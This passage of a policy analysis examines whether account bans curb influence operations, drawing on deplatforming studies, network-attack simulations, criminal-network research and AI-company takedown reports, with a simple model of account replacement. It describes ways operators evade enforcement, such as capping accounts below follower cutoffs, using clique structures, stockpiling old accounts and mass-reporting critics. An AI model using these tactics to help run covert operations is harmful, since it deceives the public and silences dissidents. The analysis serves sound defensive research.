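The main difficulty in measuring a ban's effect is that platforms tend to ban people after a scandal. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a scandal can only increase later attention, so the true effect of a ban must be at least as large as their estimate. That is plausible in most cases, but a scandal can also cost someone a job or a television programme and make them less visible a year later. In such cases, the estimate would include a decline that the ban did not cause. Google searches also mostly reflect the wider public's curiosity, since fans who already know an influencer's website don't need to search for it.

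### When the audience moves

Fans who seek someone out are harder to stop. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened when Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, on 11 January 2021. Parler stayed offline until 25 February.

The researchers used data from people the Nielsen Company had paid to let it track their browsing. They compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe platforms. The shutdown raised the chance that a Parler user would visit another fringe platform on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Total activity on fringe platforms, including Parler, did not change significantly.

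This was the loss of a whole platform during a political crisis, so it is weak evidence about banning individuals. The comparison also assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the shutdown. But the contrast with the influencer study is useful. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that bans work best against people whom users come across by chance, such as Alex Jones on Twitter, and worst when a dedicated audience seeks out the material. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that conspiracy communities withstand bans better than other communities.

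Premise 3 depends on who would have seen the posts. A ban can cut a message off from casual readers on the main platform even if every loyal follower moves to another site. An influence operation meant to persuade the undecided would lose those readers, but one meant to radicalise people who already agree might lose very little.

### The "disinformation dozen"

In March 2021, campaigners argued that platforms could deal with much of the vaccine misinformation by acting against a few people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Disinformation Dozen* (2021) attributed up to 65% of a sample of anti-vaccine content to 12 individuals and organisations. People had posted or shared the sampled content 812,000 times on Facebook and Twitter in about six weeks.

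The Independent reported that the share was up to 73% on Facebook but only up to 17% on Twitter. Facebook supplied 689,000 of the 812,000 posts and shares, so it largely determined the combined figure. Even on the campaigners' own figures, removing the 12 would have had far less effect on Twitter.

Facebook rejected the claim. Bickert (2021), the company's head of content policy, wrote in *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* that the 12 were responsible for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content. She objected that the sample contained only 483 items from 30 groups, some with as few as 2,500 members. Ahmed (2021), the center's chief executive, replied in *Fact-Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign* that the figure was irrelevant because it included every post about vaccines, and that it left out material by the 12 that ordinary users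 had reposted as their own images or videos.

The two percentages differ by a factor of more than 1,000, but they measure different things.

| | Campaigners' figure for Facebook | Facebook's figure |
|---|---|---|
| What counts towards the 12 | Content that originated with them, whoever posted it | Their own posts about vaccines and links to their websites |
| What it is a share of | Anti-vaccine content from 30 groups | All vaccine-related content |
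| Unit | Posts and shares | Views |
| Result | Up to 73% | About 0.05% |

The different denominators alone could explain the gap. Suppose the 12 received 0.05% of all vaccine-related views, all on anti-vaccine posts. If anti-vaccine posts made up 1% of vaccine-related views, the 12 would account for 5% of anti-vaccine views. If the share were only 0.07%, they would account for about 71%, close to the campaigners' figure. We would need the total views of anti-vaccine posts to know which is closer to the truth, and Ahmed complained that Facebook would not disclose that number.

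Neither percentage estimates how many views of false claims would disappear if the 12 were removed, which is what a platform considering removal needs to know. The campaigners' sample is too narrow. As Nieman Lab pointed out, it covers 30 anti-vaccine groups, not medical misinformation across Facebook, and people who join such groups may be especially likely to share posts by the movement's leaders. Facebook's figure is too broad because it covers all vaccine content, and a small share of that could still be most of the harmful part.

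The dispute also did not provide a clean test of removal. By August 2021, Facebook had removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to the 12, and had penalised nearly two dozen others, for example by ranking their posts lower. But according to Ahmed, Facebook and Instagram had fully removed only one of the 12, who together still had 6.3 million followers on the two platforms.

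### The people who shared the most

The 12 were well-known campaigners, but little-known people spread much false news. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) linked 664,391 Twitter accounts to US voter records. Between August and November 2020, 2,107 people in this panel, or 0.3%, posted 80% of its links to fake news sites. The paper compared these "supersharers" with heavy sharers of other political news and with a random sample of the panel.

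Supersharers were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, so most of them mainly spread other people's posts. The researchers found no sign of widespread automation and estimated that at most about 7% were bots. They suggest this may be why many supersharers survived Twitter's purges of fake accounts.

The 80% figure probably overstates how effective removal would be, because it measures what people posted rather than what others saw. Only 5.2% of the panel followed a supersharer. On average, supersharers supplied 24% of the fake news these followers could see from the accounts they followed. Deleting all 2,107 supersharers would have left the average follower with about three-quarters of that material, and would have affected everyone else only through longer chains of retweets.

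Baribi-Bartov and colleagues propose targeting supersharers or limiting how often anyone can retweet. A limit would leave every account in place and mostly inconvenience the heaviest users, but it would also restrict people who share a lot of accurate news, including many supersharers. The researchers do not know whether the supersharers meant to mislead anyone, were engaged in political activism, or believed what they shared.

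### What carries over to AI-driven operations

All these bans took place before operators could easily use language models to run large numbers of accounts. The people removed had well-known names, recognisable voices and, in many cases, audiences built over years. Alex Jones could not return to Twitter under an unknown name and expect the same followers. Keeping the same name helps a banned person rebuild an audience. Ahmed reported that Rizza Islam, one of the 12, had gained nearly 65,000 followers on a new Instagram account. AI personas usually aren't famous, and their operators can replace them if they are banned.

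The 63% drop in attention after a ban probably doesn't carry over to AI-driven operations either, because most of the AI-driven accounts that OpenAI has described had hardly any attention to lose.

The Facebook removals would be the best guide if an AI-driven operation had built a real community around its personas. Removing the personas might then lead followers to see less of the operation's message and repeat it less, as the hate groups' audiences did. But Facebook achieved that by removing hundreds of core members at once. If a platform removed only the operation's most connected personas, the rest could tell followers where to find the replacements.

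Evidence about banned influencers applies more directly to real commentators who share an operation's posts. Banning these commentators would probably reduce attention to them, as it did with other influencers. The operation would lose reach only to the extent that it depended on them, and its operators could try to interest other commentators.

### The cost of removing a real person

Suppose a commentator posts 1,000 times a year and unwittingly repeats an operation's false claims in two of those posts. A permanent ban would remove all 1,000, but deleting only the two would prevent the same harm if the platform found them in time. The ban would prevent more harm only if the commentator is likely to keep repeating the operation's claims and the platform is likely to miss them.

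The platform can also be wrong about what is false. Bickert conceded that scientific guidance on COVID-19 had changed during the pandemic and that people had no shared definition of misinformation. Ahmed said there were reports that Facebook had penalised vaccine advocates because it struggled to distinguish between different kinds of vaccine posts. Mistakenly banning a hub does more harm than mistakenly deleting one post, because everyone who chose to follow the account loses access to it.

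Banning political figures can also damage trust in the platform. Conservatives had long accused Twitter of bias, and those in Buntain and Snegovaya's survey were less likely than others to remain active. A foreign operation trying to convince Americans that technology companies were silencing them could exploit a ban on a popular critic of data centres.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest temporary bans as a compromise, since platforms often explain permanent bans poorly and offer no clear way to be reinstated. They found no significant difference in attention after the two kinds of ban, but the estimate is very imprecise. On Google, attention after a temporary ban could plausibly have been anywhere from about half to more than twice what it was after a permanent one. That range is too wide to conclude that the two work equally well, though a temporary ban is easier to correct.

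### Ranking, labels and warnings

Reduced ranking keeps the account but shows its posts to fewer people. Facebook used it against some pages linked to the 12 vaccine campaigners. Ahmed replied that the measures were either not in place or not working, because the group had gained 91,000 followers in a month. That growth doesn't prove Ahmed's claim, since nobody knows how many followers the group would have gained without the penalties. Reduced ranking is also hard for account holders to notice or appeal unless the platform tells them about it.

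There is better evidence that labels do little to reduce an account's following or change what it posts. X lets users attach corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) tracked the users behind 3,516 corrected posts, comparing those whose notes appeared at different times, and found that they did not lose a meaningful number of followers. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable change in users' later misleading posts across 8,694 cases, whether the users had many followers or few. Asking followers to act seems no more effective. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which prompts to people who followed misinformation accounts did not change whom they followed.

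Corrections also tend to arrive late. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) examined false posts about the war in Ukraine and found that the median post received 90% of its retweets within 28 hours, usually before anyone had published a debunking article. Banning the account after such an article appeared would usually be too late to prevent most of that post's retweets.

Unlike these corrections, a private warning could reveal to a commentator that a covert operation was behind the post. A person acting in good faith might care about that more than about a dispute over facts. The Community Notes results give reason for caution, but they concern people who wrote misleading posts in general, many of whom presumably stood by them. A platform could test such warnings by sending them to a random half of the real users who had reposted an operation's accounts, then comparing what the two halves later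 shared.

Even a partly successful appeal might reduce the original author's reach. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports that a campaign against hateful posts also led people it had never targeted to repost the original authors less. The order of reposts did not suggest that the campaign had merely broken chains of reposts. The researchers think the platform's ranking system showed the authors' posts to fewer people once engagement fell. If false political posts behave similarly, persuading some commentators not to share them would also make them less visible to other users.

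Platforms can also give users more information about suspected fake accounts. X began showing where accounts are located, and *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that accounts giving a false location became less active. Showing locations puts pressure on foreign operators without penalizing the people who repost them.

If a platform has already identified the operation's originator, it may not need to act against the commentator. On X, a repost disappears when the original does, so in the six-account example, deleting account B would also remove the post from the feeds of A's followers. If A had saved the cartoon and shared it in a new post, the platform would have to deal with that copy separately, and could start by telling A where the cartoon came from.

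## How operations replace removed accounts

When a platform removes one of an influence operation's accounts, the operators can open another. If they do, premise 6 (that removed accounts stay gone) is false. In this section, "hubs" means the operation's own best-connected accounts. Real, popular accounts come up only where operators use a platform's removal rules against them.

### Why one threshold is not enough

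The removal threshold is the share of nodes that must be missing at the same time for a network to break up. Suppose that share is 18%, as it was for the artificial network that Albert and colleagues attacked, and a platform deletes the most connected 5% of accounts each week. Without replacement, the network breaks up in the fourth week. If the operators add as many accounts as they lose each week, no more than 5% are ever missing, so the network never reaches the threshold.

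A network can replace every removed account and still break into disconnected groups, because new accounts usually have fewer links than the hubs they replace. The outcome depends on which accounts the new ones link to, and the formulas for a fixed network leave that out.

### Repeated attacks on a simulated network

Nagaraja and Anderson, in *The topology of covert conflict*, turned the single attack into a contest of many rounds. They used a Barabási–Albert network of 400 nodes, in which each new node had arrived with three links. A round had three stages:

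1. The attacker deletes the ten nodes with the most links.
2. The defenders recruit ten new nodes.
3. The remaining nodes may rearrange their links.

In some versions, a hub protected itself by splitting into several nodes that shared its outside links equally. These nodes formed either a ring, where each was linked to two others, or a clique, where each was linked to all the others.

| Defenders' response | Outcome |
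|---|---|
| No replacement | Breaks up after 2 rounds |
| New nodes link at random | Breaks up after 3 rounds |
| New nodes link preferentially to hubs | Breaks up after 4 rounds |
| Hubs split into rings | Breaks up after about 12 rounds |
| Hubs split into cliques | Still connected after 30 rounds |

If an operation replaces a removed hub with another hub, whoever is removing accounts has a new target every round. A clique, in which every account is linked to every other, is harder to find and to damage. If a hub's 30 links are split evenly among five accounts in a clique, each has six outside links and four inside the clique. With ten links each, they rank far below the original hub, and deleting one removes only a fifth of the outside links.

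Ranking nodes by betweenness worked better against cliques. The largest component stayed at about 400 nodes until the network split in round 14, after which the component settled at about 200. Larger cliques preserved more of the network. The largest component ended at about 150 nodes with cliques of eight and almost 300 with cliques of 20.

The order of these results is more trustworthy than the number of rounds. Two rounds remove only 20 nodes, or 5%, but under Dorogovtsev and Mendes' exact condition, a Barabási–Albert network with a minimum degree of 3 should survive until it has lost about 34% of its nodes. That would take 14 rounds without replacement. Nagaraja and Anderson grew their network from 40 initial nodes but do not describe the links among them, and an unusual pattern of links there could have made the network fragile.

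Kim and Anderson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Robustness of Networks*, objected that the earlier contest covered only one network and assumed defenders needed no resources to create links. They tested 15 networks, gave every new node a fixed number of links, and did not let defenders rearrange existing links. The best response was usually to link new nodes to existing nodes with low betweenness. In a network of 1,224 political blogs, this left the largest component undamaged after 100 rounds and 1,000 deleted nodes, even though each new node had only half the average number of links.

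Real operators know all their accounts, while the platform has to find them. The simulated defenders lacked this advantage because in Nagaraja and Anderson's contest, the attacker saw the whole network and each defending node saw only its own surroundings. However, real operators can decide only which of their own accounts repost one another. They cannot transfer a deleted account's real followers to its replacement, so the success of cliques in the simulation is weak evidence of how quickly an operation can rebuild an audience.

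### Criminal networks after arrests

Police have long faced the same problem with gangs and drug traffickers. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) uses Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 to build a simulation in which people choose their contacts and whether to take part in crime. In the simulation, arresting people with high betweenness was among the most effective strategies, but the effect wore off as the network adapted. The paper also cites Operation Venetic, in which police in France, Britain and the Netherlands arrested more than 800 people in 2020. British drug markets quickly rebounded to record levels.

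*The Paradox of Intervention* also summarises simulations by Duijn and colleagues (2014), in which the contacts of a removed criminal searched their own network for a replacement, choosing by number of links, by social distance or at random. The average path between members became shorter after the removals, probably because the new links joined people who had been further apart. In *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, Diviák (2024) simulated the disruption of a street gang and likewise warns that recovery can make a network more cohesive.

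Data from an online drug market show most clearly how a fixed network differs from one that responds. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, studied 16,847 sales between 169 sellers and 7,126 buyers. In the fixed network, deleting ten sellers left 20.3% of buyers without any seller. When the researchers simulated how the market would develop if buyers could switch sellers, deleting roughly the best-connected fifth of sellers made no significant difference to the number of sales.

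Two other small interventions did better. Deleting the least connected fifth of buyers reduced sales by 13.2%, and cutting sellers' ratings by 20% reduced them by 13.1%. Removing the most connected sellers worked best only when done on a larger scale. Attacks also made the simulated buyers and sellers more cautious, which left the market more vulnerable to later attacks.

Influence operations probably recover more easily than criminal networks. *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* (2020) explains that criminals often look for replacements among people they already know, because they need partners they can trust. An operator who controls both the removed account and its replacement doesn't need to find a trusted partner. In the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), Lees suggests that misinformation networks also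 reorganise under pressure, but the Dutch study did not test any misinformation networks.

### A simple model of replacement

A simple model can illustrate how replacement limits the effect of removal, though it doesn't estimate that effect for any real operation. Suppose an operator opens *c* accounts a week, each account gains *g* followers a week, and the platform removes any account that reaches *F* followers.

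1. Each account lasts *F*/*g* weeks.
2. The operator therefore has *cF*/*g* accounts at any time.
3. Their follower counts are spread evenly between zero and *F*, so the average is *F*/2.

Multiplying the number of accounts by the average gives the total number of follower links:

*cF*²/(2*g*).

If an operator opens 100 accounts a week, each gains 50 followers a week, and accounts are removed when they reach 1,000 followers, each account lasts 20 weeks. The operator therefore has 2,000 accounts at a time with an average of 500 followers, or one million follower links. Halving the cutoff to 500 halves both the number of accounts and their average following, so the total falls to 250,000. The operator would have to open 400 accounts a week to get back to one million.

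At either cutoff, the platform removes as many accounts each week as the operator opens. The number of removals therefore measures how quickly the operator opens accounts, but not how large an audience the operation keeps.

A single well-timed purge can still help, even if the operator eventually replaces every account. If the platform deleted all 2,000 accounts at once, the operator would have only 22,500 follower links after three weeks and would need 20 weeks to regain one million. A purge shortly before an election could therefore keep the operation small until the vote.

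The model can also show how much is gained by targeting the largest accounts. Suppose the platform instead finds a fixed share *h* of the accounts each week, whatever their size. The operator then has *c*/*h* accounts with an average of *g*/*h* followers, for a total of

*cg*/*h*².

If the platform finds 5% of accounts a week, they last 20 weeks on average, the same as with the cutoff of 1,000. But the total is two million instead of one million, because some accounts survive by chance long enough to become very large. Targeting hubs therefore halves the total in this model. Finding accounts in half the time would cut the total to a quarter.

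The cutoff works only if the operator doesn't react to it. An operator who knew about it could stop each account at 999 followers, and the platform would remove no accounts. After a year, the operation would have about 4.2 million follower links.

The model also assumes that the platform can tell which accounts are fake and that all accounts grow at the same rate, but most fake accounts attract few followers, and a few may attract many. The number of follower links can exceed the number of people following, because one person may follow several of the accounts. The model also leaves out replies and recommendations.

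### What AI makes cheaper

AI lowers the cost of writing posts and running personas, so it mainly lets an operator open more accounts. Suppose replacing an account costs $10: $9 for staff to write posts and develop a persona, and $1 for a phone number and a share of a device. A budget of $1,000 a week then pays for the 100 accounts in the example.

If AI cuts the cost of staff to $1, the same budget pays for 500 accounts, and the total rises to five million follower links. To bring it back to one million, the platform would have to lower its cutoff to about 450 followers or raise the cost of the phone number and device from $1 to $9. These prices are invented, but they show why the costs AI doesn't reduce matter more as writing gets cheaper.

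AI does not supply an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-generated posts, some of which received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo, quoted by the Los Angeles news outlet LAist, made a similar point about the company's first takedowns of influence operations, saying that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution.

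Some operators therefore try to make their accounts last. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report wanted to build trustworthy personas around daily life and considered using Facebook advertisements to reach new audiences. They also tried to anticipate how the platform would enforce its rules.

AI cannot make a new account old, but operators can keep a stock of old ones. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said in January 2026 that the Chinese government had 5–10 million accounts registered before X restricted sign-ups. At 100 accounts a week, five million would last more than 900 years. Bier said the government used such accounts to flood search results with pornography during political unrest, so that people in China could not find current information. This tactic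 needs no followers, so removing hubs would do nothing against it.

### Takedowns from 2019 to 2026

Large removals have not ended Chinese influence operations on Twitter, now X. Zhang recounts that in August 2019, Twitter disclosed 936 accounts targeting the Hong Kong protests and a spam network of about 200,000 more. That network was roughly the size of the farm X announced seven years later. In 2020, Twitter disclosed another operation, with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers, which also spread false narratives about the protests. The disclosures show that the activity continued on a large scale, but not that the same people had replaced their lost accounts.

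OpenAI saw progress reports on an operation against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, because a person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit them. According to the reports, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. The campaign had begun in late October 2025, and in November OpenAI still found accounts posting its memes, some under a reworded hashtag. One account on X joined in after ten months without posting. These accounts may have survived the removals or replaced removed ones, but the campaign continued.

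The campaign did not find much of an audience, though. Most of the posts OpenAI found on X had no engagement, and none of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views. Another report by the same person listed over 50,000 posts by their unit on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. Such an operation may be able to replace accounts easily partly because most of them have no following to rebuild.

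X also removed many accounts in 2026. In July it removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Bier objected to people using AI to engage with others automatically, and X presented the removal as a measure against spam, not against an influence operation. In October, X suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia, according to Sunil's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026). That was less than three weeks before the US midterm elections, when the model suggests a purge could be most useful.

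Two weeks later, the research company Graphika reported that Spamouflage, a long-running campaign linked to China, was active on X. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) describes an account that appears to have replaced one that was removed. Four other accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity were now boosting personas posing as Trump supporters. This is direct evidence against premise 6, but it covers only a few accounts, and nothing connects them to the 13,000 that X had suspended.

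Darren Linvill, who also examined the data-centre farm, told Tang there was "no chance" that Spamouflage would tip the balance in a real political conversation. Linvill considers it more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad and suppressing their views. A new account with no followers may do this nearly as well as the one it replaces, because its targets see the abuse in replies.

AI companies can ban operators from their models, but this does not remove the operators' social media accounts. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced bans on ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russian one ran a fake research organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of its published material appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they were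 working for. These employees could have continued without ChatGPT. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) that the Iranian operation used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles. Banning the ChatGPT accounts would make new articles harder to write but leave the old ones online.

Operators can also change models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to an actor whose operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. In the Takaichi case, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan the campaign, but the campaign apparently went ahead. The user's reports mentioned experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which operators can run on their own computers, where no AI company can ban them.

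### Sign-ups, identity checks and shared infrastructure

A platform can also make accounts harder to replace. The table shows how the alternatives would work in the model.

| Measure | Effect in the model | How operators can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the follower cutoff | Halving *F* cuts the total to a quarter | Keep accounts below the cutoff |
| Limit sign-ups | Halving *c* halves the total | Use old, bought or stolen accounts |
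| Check identities | Raises the cost of each account, which lowers *c* | Recruit real people |
| Trace shared infrastructure | Doubling *h* cuts the total to a quarter | Separate the accounts |

**Sign-up limits** don't require the platform to know which accounts are fake, but they inconvenience real new users and do nothing about accounts that already exist. One of the accounts Graphika flagged had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, while posting pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika could not tell whether the original owner had sold the account, had it stolen, or lost control of it in some other way. At 50 followers a week, a new account would need 77 years to grow that large. A platform that limits sign-ups would also need to watch for established accounts that suddenly change their subject or login location.

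Identity checks would make mass registration more expensive, but they could endanger people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. In reports to ChatGPT, the Chinese user described police arresting and interrogating a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. A platform that recorded its users' identities would hold the information those police want. The checks might also miss operations that employ real people, like the Russian one in Latin America.

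Operators can also turn stricter enforcement against genuine, well-connected accounts. The same reports claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguing on X, then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI found in November 2025 that X had restricted Hui's account, which had about 11,000 followers, but could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. If a platform automatically removed popular accounts after enough complaints, operators could silence their critics by reporting them in large numbers.

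Acting against the infrastructure that accounts share does not require ranking the accounts. In *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the US Department of Justice reports that it seized two domain names that Russian operators had used to create an AI-assisted bot farm. It also searched 968 accounts on X, and X suspended those that were still active. At the same time, US, Canadian and Dutch agencies published details of the farm's software so that other platforms could recognise it. The department published its announcement on the day of the action, too early to show whether the operators rebuilt the farm.

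Platforms can do something similar with IP addresses, login patterns and device information, which DiResta notes are visible to them but not to outside researchers. Suppose a platform finds 1% of an operation's accounts a week by examining them individually. Accounts would last 100 weeks on average, so in the model the operation would settle at 50 million follower links. If each device ran 20 accounts and finding one exposed the other 19, the average account would last only five weeks. The total would fall to 125,000 links, 400 times fewer.

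The real gain would be lower, because some links between accounts would be misleading. Many people share an internet connection at a university or workplace, for example, so a platform could not safely delete every account that used the same IP address. Operators can also give each account its own device, phone number and connection. That would protect the other accounts when the platform found one, but it would make each account more expensive, and AI does little to reduce that cost.
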